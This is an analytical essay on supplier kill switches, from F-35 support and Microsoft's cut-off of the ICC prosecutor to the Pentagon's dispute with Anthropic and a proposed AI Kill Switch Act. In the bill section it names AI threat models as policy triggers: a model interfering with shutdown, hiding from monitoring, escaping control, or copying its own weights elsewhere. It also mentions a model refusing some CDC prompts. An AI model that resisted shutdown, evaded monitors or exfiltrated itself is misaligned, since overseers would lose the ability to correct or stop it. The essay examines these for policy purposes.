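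Buyers of air defence have been more willing to leave American suppliers. In September 2025 Denmark rejected the American Patriot missile system for a European one, citing price and timing. The Stimson Center's *In Greenland's Shadow* (2026) suggests that Trump's hostility also contributed. Switzerland ordered Patriots but began looking at a second system, made in Europe, after learning that its order would arrive four or five years late because Washington was supplying Ukraine first. The Swiss were responding to an actual delay and could buy a comparable European system, whereas Europe has no stealth fighter to sell.

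### What Israel obtained

Israel is the only country allowed to operate a fully independent system for its F-35s, according to The Aviationist. Its version, the F-35I, carries Israeli electronic-warfare and communications equipment, and Israeli software runs alongside Lockheed's. Israel can therefore change how its jets respond to an enemy radar without waiting for an American laboratory. It also has a jet built for testing, so its engineers can try new weapons in Israel.

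That protects Israel against losing updates but much less against losing parts. In December 2023, two months into the war in Gaza, the head of the F-35 programme office told Congress that his staff were rushing spare parts to Israel. Since Israel needed urgent deliveries that early, it could not have fought for long without them.

Several things probably explain why other buyers did not get the same terms. Israel has its own electronic warfare industry, long experience of modifying American jets, and unusually strong support in Congress. Most European customers joined a programme meant to save money by keeping everyone's jets alike, and each national version would need its own testing and upgrades. Other buyers have already signed, so they would have little left to bargain with if they asked for Israel's terms today.

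### Microsoft's promises to Europe

On 30 April 2025, before the press had reported the loss of the ICC prosecutor's email, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised European customers that the company would "promptly and vigorously contest" any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, going to court if necessary. Microsoft said it would write this promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, which would make it legally binding.

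Smith also said that if Microsoft lost, it would keep backup copies of its code in a secure store in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them. Those partners could then try to keep the services running without Microsoft.

Microsoft's pledge to sue is valuable because an American government would have to defend a suspension in court. But a lawsuit does not pause an order unless the court agrees, and customers could be without email while they waited. The pledge also addresses an order to suspend operations in Europe, whereas the sanctions on the prosecutor targeted one man. Its wording best fits an attack on a whole country's cloud services, which is the least likely kind of cut-off.

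The backup code would help a partner that already had data centres, trained staff and current copies of customers' files. Microsoft's cloud changes constantly, so the partner would also need people who could fix security flaws in millions of lines of Microsoft's code. Without them, the customer would avoid a sudden cut-off but gradually lose support.

The International Criminal Court chose to change supplier rather than rely on a supplier's promises. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government. openDesk is open source, so anyone may read, change and run its code. If the supplier withdrew, the court could keep running its existing copy and hire someone else to maintain it.

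Although the court has only about 1,800 workstations, it apparently still needed the Treasury's exemption for American software a year later. Its investigators also use databases and security tools that a new word processor does not replace.

### Escrow, notice periods and continuity plans

Microsoft's Swiss code store is a version of source-code escrow, which customers have used for decades. The supplier gives a neutral agent the program's source code, the form that programmers can read and edit. The contract requires the agent to release the code if certain events occur, usually the supplier's bankruptcy or failure to maintain the product. A careful customer also pays the agent to check that the deposit is complete and can be turned into a working program.

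Escrow works best when the supplier has disappeared and nobody objects to the release of the code. It is less dependable when a government orders the supplier to cut off a customer, because the contract may not list sanctions as grounds for release and the escrow agent may be subject to the same sanctions as the supplier. If the agent is American, releasing the code to a sanctioned customer could be a crime. A buyer can reduce these risks by choosing an agent in another country, naming government orders in the contract and arranging to receive the code before a dispute begins. Code for a hosted service is still of little use without a copy of the customer's data and computers to run it on.

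A notice period requires the supplier to warn the customer before ending a service, often 30 or 90 days ahead. If the supplier is ending the service for commercial reasons, this gives the customer time to export files and sign with another supplier. Notice periods give little protection against a government, because suppliers' contracts commonly let them suspend service at once when the law requires it. Anthropic, for example, shut off its two models on the evening it received the Commerce Department's letter in June 2026. American businesses got six months to wind up their dealings with the ICC, but the US government set that period and could have made it shorter.

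The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier for customers to leave a cloud supplier. A customer has to give at most two months' notice before switching, and the old supplier normally has 30 days to complete the move. From January 2027, suppliers may not charge for switching. These rules help a customer that leaves before a crisis, but they do not require an American company to disobey an American order.

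A continuity plan is the only one of these measures that does not depend on the supplier. The customer keeps recent copies of its data somewhere the supplier cannot reach, chooses a substitute service and practises using it. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) urges organisations to plan for an AI shutdown. He also describes two bills introduced in Congress that September, after the AI Kill Switch Act in July. A plan cannot keep the original service running, and it costs money even in years without a shutdown. Rehearsal is probably the part most worth paying for, because Microsoft's customers, for example, may not discover how many other programs use their Microsoft log-in until they try working without it.

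### Nvidia's chips and China's suspicions

China raised the same fear about an American product in 2025, but it had much more power to act on it. Nvidia had designed its H20 AI chip to be weak enough to sell to China under US export rules. In April the US government stopped those sales by requiring a licence, and in July it agreed to allow them again. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20 and to hand over documents.

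The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking technology, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. The regulator published no evidence that an H20 chip contained either technology.

Nvidia replied on 5 August in a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber, who wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that any such mechanism would be a permanent flaw that hackers could find, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He distinguished this from phone features such as remote wiping, which the owner controls. California's phone law is also based on that distinction.

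Reber's argument that hackers could exploit a kill switch is a good one, and the attack on KA-SAT supports it. His denial that Nvidia's chips contain one is harder to check. Nvidia had a reason to deny it, with billions of dollars of Chinese sales at stake, and outsiders cannot easily inspect a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Still, nobody has found an undisclosed switch, and such a discovery would be ruinous for Nvidia everywhere.

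Most of the American proposals concerned where chips are located. The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method is for the chip to respond to a coded message from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. This check can reveal a smuggled chip but doesn't disable it, and it doesn't work on a chip with no network connection. Bill Foster, a congressman who supported the idea, also wanted a way to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which would be a vendor kill switch.

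Congress did not pass the bill in 2025. That December, Nvidia announced optional software that data-centre operators could use to monitor their own chips, including their location. Nvidia repeated that the chips had no kill switch. Because owners can decline to use the software, it will not catch many smugglers, but it gives honest customers little to fear.

Meanwhile, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. The low sales had causes beyond the security allegation. Beijing wanted companies to buy chips from Huawei and other Chinese firms, and Washington had just halted H20 sales for three months. A Chinese company that dismissed the backdoor allegation could still avoid depending on a chip that it might be unable to buy next year.

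### What it costs to leave

Fighters are the slowest of the three products to replace. Switzerland's older jets reach the end of their lives around 2032, and armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement office, warned that without the F-35 the country could not guarantee the security of its airspace after that. David Jordan of King's College London told Dazio and Copp that European industry could build what it needs within a decade if governments pooled their money. Canada has already spent more than a year and a half deciding whether to abandon the F-35.

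Replacing office software takes months or a few years. The ICC has not published its costs, but the German state of Schleswig-Holstein is a useful comparison. In 2025 it moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software in about six months. The state said it would spend €9 million on the changeover in 2026 and save more than €15 million in licence fees. Some specialised programs still needed Microsoft's products, so the last part will probably be the hardest.

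A company can install different AI chips within months if it can get them, but it has to rewrite software made for Nvidia's. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips but run into persistent technical problems. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training while still trying to use Huawei's for inference. Even a partial switch reduces the damage a supplier can do. If Nvidia's chips became unavailable, DeepSeek would struggle to train its next model but might keep serving the current one.

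### Whether fear alone changed purchases

In none of the F-35 decisions did a buyer give up a jet it preferred and could afford only because the supplier might disable it, which would be the clearest evidence that this risk drives buyers away. Spain wanted to support European industry, Switzerland ran into a price dispute, and Canada and Portugal have not decided. Distrust of the United States probably caused some of the delay in Canada and Portugal, but it concerned the country's overall conduct as an ally, and a technical guarantee about the jet would not have removed it.

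The ICC comes closest, because it had no factories to protect and no quarrel about price. But it was responding to an actual incident, in which its prosecutor lost his email. China had experienced no such incident with Nvidia's chips, and its stated fear suited its existing industrial policy.

Buyers who fear a supplier seem more likely to leave when switching is easy. The court could change its office software in a few years, and Denmark could buy European missiles. But Denmark also bought more F-35s from the government it was worried about.

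## What carries over to AI models

Denmark could not buy a European stealth fighter because no European company sells one. A customer who loses access to an AI model, however, usually has several others to choose from, and some customers have a copy that the developer cannot switch off. The lessons from jets, tractors and e-books therefore fit some AI customers much better than others, depending mainly on whose computers run the model.

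### One order and four customers

Suppose the US government orders an American developer to stop a model everywhere. A law firm uses the model on the developer's servers, and a hospital uses it through a cloud partner. An allied navy runs a copy on an isolated network, and a university lab runs a copy it downloaded. Few companies would sell a model to a navy and also give it away, but using a single model makes the customers easier to compare.

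| | Law firm | Hospital | Navy | Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer reach the model? | Yes | Through the partner | No | No |
| Can it pick out the customer? | By account | With the partner's help | Yes | Probably not |
| Does it have authority? | Yes | Yes, unless foreign law interferes | Over new versions only | Only under the licence |
| Will the model stop? | Yes | If the partner complies | No | No |
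| Does the customer have a substitute? | Other companies' models | Other companies' models | Its own copy | Its own copy |
| Closest precedent | Nayara's office software | The ICC prosecutor's email | F-35 support | A saved copy of *1984* |

A law firm that uses a model hosted by its developer loses access the day the developer stops answering its requests, because the firm has no copy to run. Nayara Energy lost its email in the same way when Microsoft suspended the service. Identifying which customers to cut off is hard only if the order covers some people and not others, which is why Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone in June 2026. The law firm can probably switch to a rival's model by the end of the week.

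The hospital's model runs on the cloud partner's servers, so the developer has to ask the partner to stop it. The International Criminal Court's prosecutor lost his email through a similar chain of government, supplier and customer. AWS complied with Anthropic's request within hours in June, but AWS is an American company answerable to the same government. A foreign partner might have a contract to keep the hospital's service running, and its own government might reject the American order. The partner would also have the weights and the computers, so it could ignore the developer. The developer could prevent this by encrypting the weights and keeping control of the key, so that the partner's servers could not load the model without the developer's approval.

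The developer has no way to send a command to the navy's copy. It can only refuse to deliver the next version, which makes the F-35 the closest precedent. An air force that lost American support would soon be stripping some jets for parts to keep others flying, but the navy's model would still give the same answers a year later. If the copy had belonged to the US Navy, the government could have told its own staff to turn off the servers without involving the developer.

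If a developer withdraws a model that a university lab has already downloaded, the lab's copy keeps working, just as a copy of *1984* saved to a computer would have survived when Amazon deleted the book from the Kindle. The developer might threaten to sue for breach of the licence, which would probably make a university stop using the model but would not deter someone using it to break into banks.

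### Where the comparison fails

Disabling half of a group of stolen harvesters halves the wheat the thieves can bring in, but a model's weights copy perfectly, so one surviving copy can do everything the others could. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the shutdown. If the government wants to stop a malfunctioning model from disrupting thousands of businesses, it can succeed without finding every copy. If it wants to deny a hostile state the model's ability to find software flaws, the shutdown may fail because of a single missed copy.

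Model weights don't wear out or need spare parts, but they need computers to run on. The largest models require a server full of expensive chips to serve even one user well, and a service with millions of users needs whole data centres. A government that could not find every copy of a model could therefore still prevent large-scale use by targeting the data centres. The navy's chips will eventually wear out, and if Washington also blocked the sale of replacements, the navy would eventually be unable to run its model, even with the weights intact.

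Kill switches at different levels give people other than the developer a way to stop a model. Feldgoise and colleagues describe switches at levels ranging from the hardware and buildings to the software and communications that let an AI system act online. At the infrastructure level, someone could disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. Nvidia opposes building a kill switch into chips, but the owner of a data centre can turn off the power without Nvidia's help.

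Models also lose value in a way that jets do not. The navy's copy works as well as ever but falls behind as everyone else's models improve. The harm from a cut-off therefore depends on how good a replacement the customer can get. Developers cannot take back open-weight models, so the most a customer can lose is the difference in capability between the closed model it was using and the best open-weight model it can run.

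Changing models would still take work. A hospital would have to test the new model on its own tasks, and a defence ministry might refuse weights from a country it distrusted. Even so, replacing an AI developer looks much easier than replacing the F-35, which one expert estimates would take Britain a decade.

The same gap limits what a shutdown can achieve against an adversary. Withdrawing a closed model denies attackers its abilities only until an open-weight model catches up. The delay could be valuable if defenders used it to fix their software.

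Models are also harder to inspect than machines, because a developer can train a model to refuse a few tasks while working normally on most others, whereas a locked tractor does not start at all. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious.

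Those refusals didn't require a command, so a copy of the model on an isolated network could have them too. The closest precedent is the Polish trains whose locks, according to the researchers who examined them, were already in the software. The researchers could read the train's code and find the conditions that triggered the lock, but nobody can yet read billions of weights in the same way. An isolated network protects a customer from a command sent in the middle of an operation, but not from whatever the developer trained into the model beforehand.

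### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic put these questions before two courts. In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

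On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's leaders. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

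#### What Anthropic could do to Claude

The Pentagon's main theory was that Anthropic had an "operational veto" over military missions because it could disable or alter Claude while the armed forces were using it. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) answered with declarations that the company has no access to Claude once it is running on a military system, not even through classifiers, probes or other monitoring tools. According to the declarations, the company can influence Claude's behaviour "only prior to operational deployment", and the government tests and approves each version before using it.

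The military version has one safeguard that keeps working after delivery. It records a risk score for each prompt, but the California court found that Anthropic cannot see the scores and that the safeguard cannot intervene or change what the model does.

The Pentagon decides what can connect to its classified networks, so it was well placed to contradict Anthropic. But by August the government had backed away from the claim of back-door access and conceded that Claude itself was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

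The government's behaviour did not suggest much fear of a sudden shutdown either. Hegseth's designation left Claude available to the military for up to six months, and the department kept negotiating after announcing it, telling Anthropic that "we are very close here". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In the end the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, cancelling a contract worth up to $200 million, and OpenAI then agreed to provide its technology to the military, according to an AP report in Newsday.

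#### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the measures before her while the case continued. On 8 April three appeals judges in Washington refused to suspend Hegseth's designation under the other law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes them describing it as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They were also unwilling to manage how the military obtained AI during a war. The two rulings left Anthropic unable to take new Pentagon contracts but free to work for other agencies.

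At the argument in Washington on 19 May, Judge Karen Henderson said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and warned that Anthropic might add new red lines. According to Axios, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a department that distrusted a supplier could simply stop buying from it. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

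Judge Gregory Katsas made the best argument for the government. He doubted it mattered whether the court considered the military's current version or the next one it would need, because he expected AI to have changed completely within three months. If he is right about the pace, a supplier that can influence each version only before delivery still has regular chances to influence what the military uses. The main weakness of this argument is that it applies to every AI company. The government can also test each new version and keep the old one if it finds a problem, though a test may miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances.

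The final rulings conflicted too. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all the claims, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two to one.

That second case depended on the meaning of "supply chain risk". The law defines it as the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system to deny or disrupt its operation, among other things. Anthropic argued that this describes hostile actors working in secret. The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive, and that to "deny" means only "to decline to grant or allow". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the decision rested on what Anthropic did, not on its reasons.

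Henderson dissented, writing that the majority's reading makes a contractor a supply-chain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, is predictably alarmed by the ruling, but Henderson's point is serious. If openly refusing to allow a use can count as denying it, the Pentagon may be able to exclude a supplier that has no kill switch. The ruling treats a supplier's power to refuse as a danger in itself, and European owners of the F-35 have the same worry about the United States.

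On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse wrote.

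### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The Pentagon objected to Anthropic because the company might be able to stop Claude. In July 2026, while the lawsuits were under way, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models. The bill would put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge, acting through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency.

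#### Who would have to comply

The bill covers AI systems whose developers used computing power worth more than $100 million. A company would have to comply if it met three conditions:

- It operates such a system, or a product that includes one.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

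These tests would probably cover a developer and also a cloud partner that earned enough from the models it hosts. They would not cover a company that published weights but sold no access to them. However, the regulator would have to update the definitions every year and could widen or narrow them.

#### What the companies would have to be able to do

Each company would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

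1. stop inference
2. end users' access
3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
4. shut the system down

The regulator would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. An earlier version gives customers a substitute, whereas a supplier that wants to deny someone a capability tries to leave them without one. A safety shutdown causes less harm if customers have a good substitute, and the bill encourages companies to provide one.

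The government could order a shutdown only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. That means the model interfered with a lawful shutdown, hid something from a monitoring system, escaped control, or did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage. Incidents during structured testing would not count. The company would have to preserve the weights, tell users about the order as far as practical, and confirm that it had complied. Amazon gave its customers no such explanation when it deleted *1984*, and Nest destroyed the data that would have let it restart its home hubs.

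A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could take the matter to the federal appeals court in Washington. The fine for ignoring an emergency order could reach $20 million a day, and the fine for other violations $2 million a day. A company that only just met the revenue test would take in about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so even the lower fine could exceed that revenue.

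Lieu's office presented the bill as giving the government clear authority over such shutdowns, but the bill would probably not have authorised the order that Anthropic received in June. That order followed a report that researchers had bypassed a model's safeguards, and no one suggested that the model had escaped control or killed anyone. The Commerce Department would still have to rely on export law to cut off foreign users over such a concern.

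#### Copies on a customer's own network

The bill does not mention copies that run on a customer's computers, so it is unclear whether its shutdown requirement applies to them. It requires a company to be able to "stop inference of a covered technology of such covered entity", without limiting this to computers the company controls. Taken literally, that would include Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, which Anthropic cannot reach.

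The narrower reading is more plausible. The bill applies to companies that sell hosted access, which suggests its drafters had hosted models in mind. The regulator must also consider how developers make their weights available when it decides which companies and models to cover. But the bill leaves the question to the regulator, whereas an earlier bill discussed in *The Law of Stop* explicitly limited its "full shutdown" to copies the developer controlled.

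If the regulator chose the literal reading, a developer could comply by requiring a connection into the isolated network or by delivering the weights with a key that expires unless the developer renews it. The connection would end the isolation and give attackers the kind of channel they used against Viasat's modems. The expiring key would need no connection, but the developer could disable the model by not renewing the key, and the Pentagon objected to Anthropic over much less than that.

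A more worrying gap in the bill is that a developer ordered by the government to stop inference could do so only on machines it controlled. One of the bill's examples of lost control is a model that gains access to its own weights without permission, and such a model might copy itself to somebody else's computers. Feldgoise and colleagues think that an AI agent that escaped without its operator noticing might require several broader kill switches and more coordination. Blocking an internet address or an account might be enough to stop a criminal using a commercial model.

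### Who should be able to stop a model

Other proposals soon followed Lieu's bill, H.R. 9917. On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order intended to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of an AI kill switch. The order is weaker than Lieu's bill, which would impose daily fines, because an executive order mainly directs a state's own agencies. California also could not decide what the Pentagon runs on a federal network. Members of both houses of Congress have introduced further kill-switch bills.

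These proposals respond to public alarm. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll taken after a summer of "rogue" AI incidents, in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity and half wanted development paused. Klaassen and Frazier nevertheless object that it is dangerously unclear who would use the kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

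Lieu's bill does fairly well on the first two points, since it names the official in charge and lists the actions a company must be able to take. It is much vaguer about when a shutdown is justified. Under the bill, a model has escaped control if it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. That could describe a model seizing a power station, but also an office assistant that reorganises a folder nobody asked it to touch. The order must be proportionate to the incident, which should prevent the most unreasonable uses, but the secretary would decide what was proportionate, and the company would have to obey before any court reviewed the decision.

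Military buyers who fear a kill switch and safety advocates who demand one disagree less than they seem to. The Pentagon fears a switch that the supplier controls, and it can already stop its own copy of Claude by turning off the servers. California's phone law settled a similar problem by giving the phone's owner control of the lock.

Giving the customer control over shutdown works only if the customer is willing to use it. A navy might be pleased with a model that the developer had come to consider dangerous, in which case nobody with access would want to turn it off. A remote switch would let the developer overrule the navy, but the developer might not know when to use it. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that anyone ordering a shutdown has to know the source of the incident and which intervention would stop it with the least disruption. Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude,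 so even if it had a kill switch, it would have to rely on the Pentagon to report that something had gone wrong.
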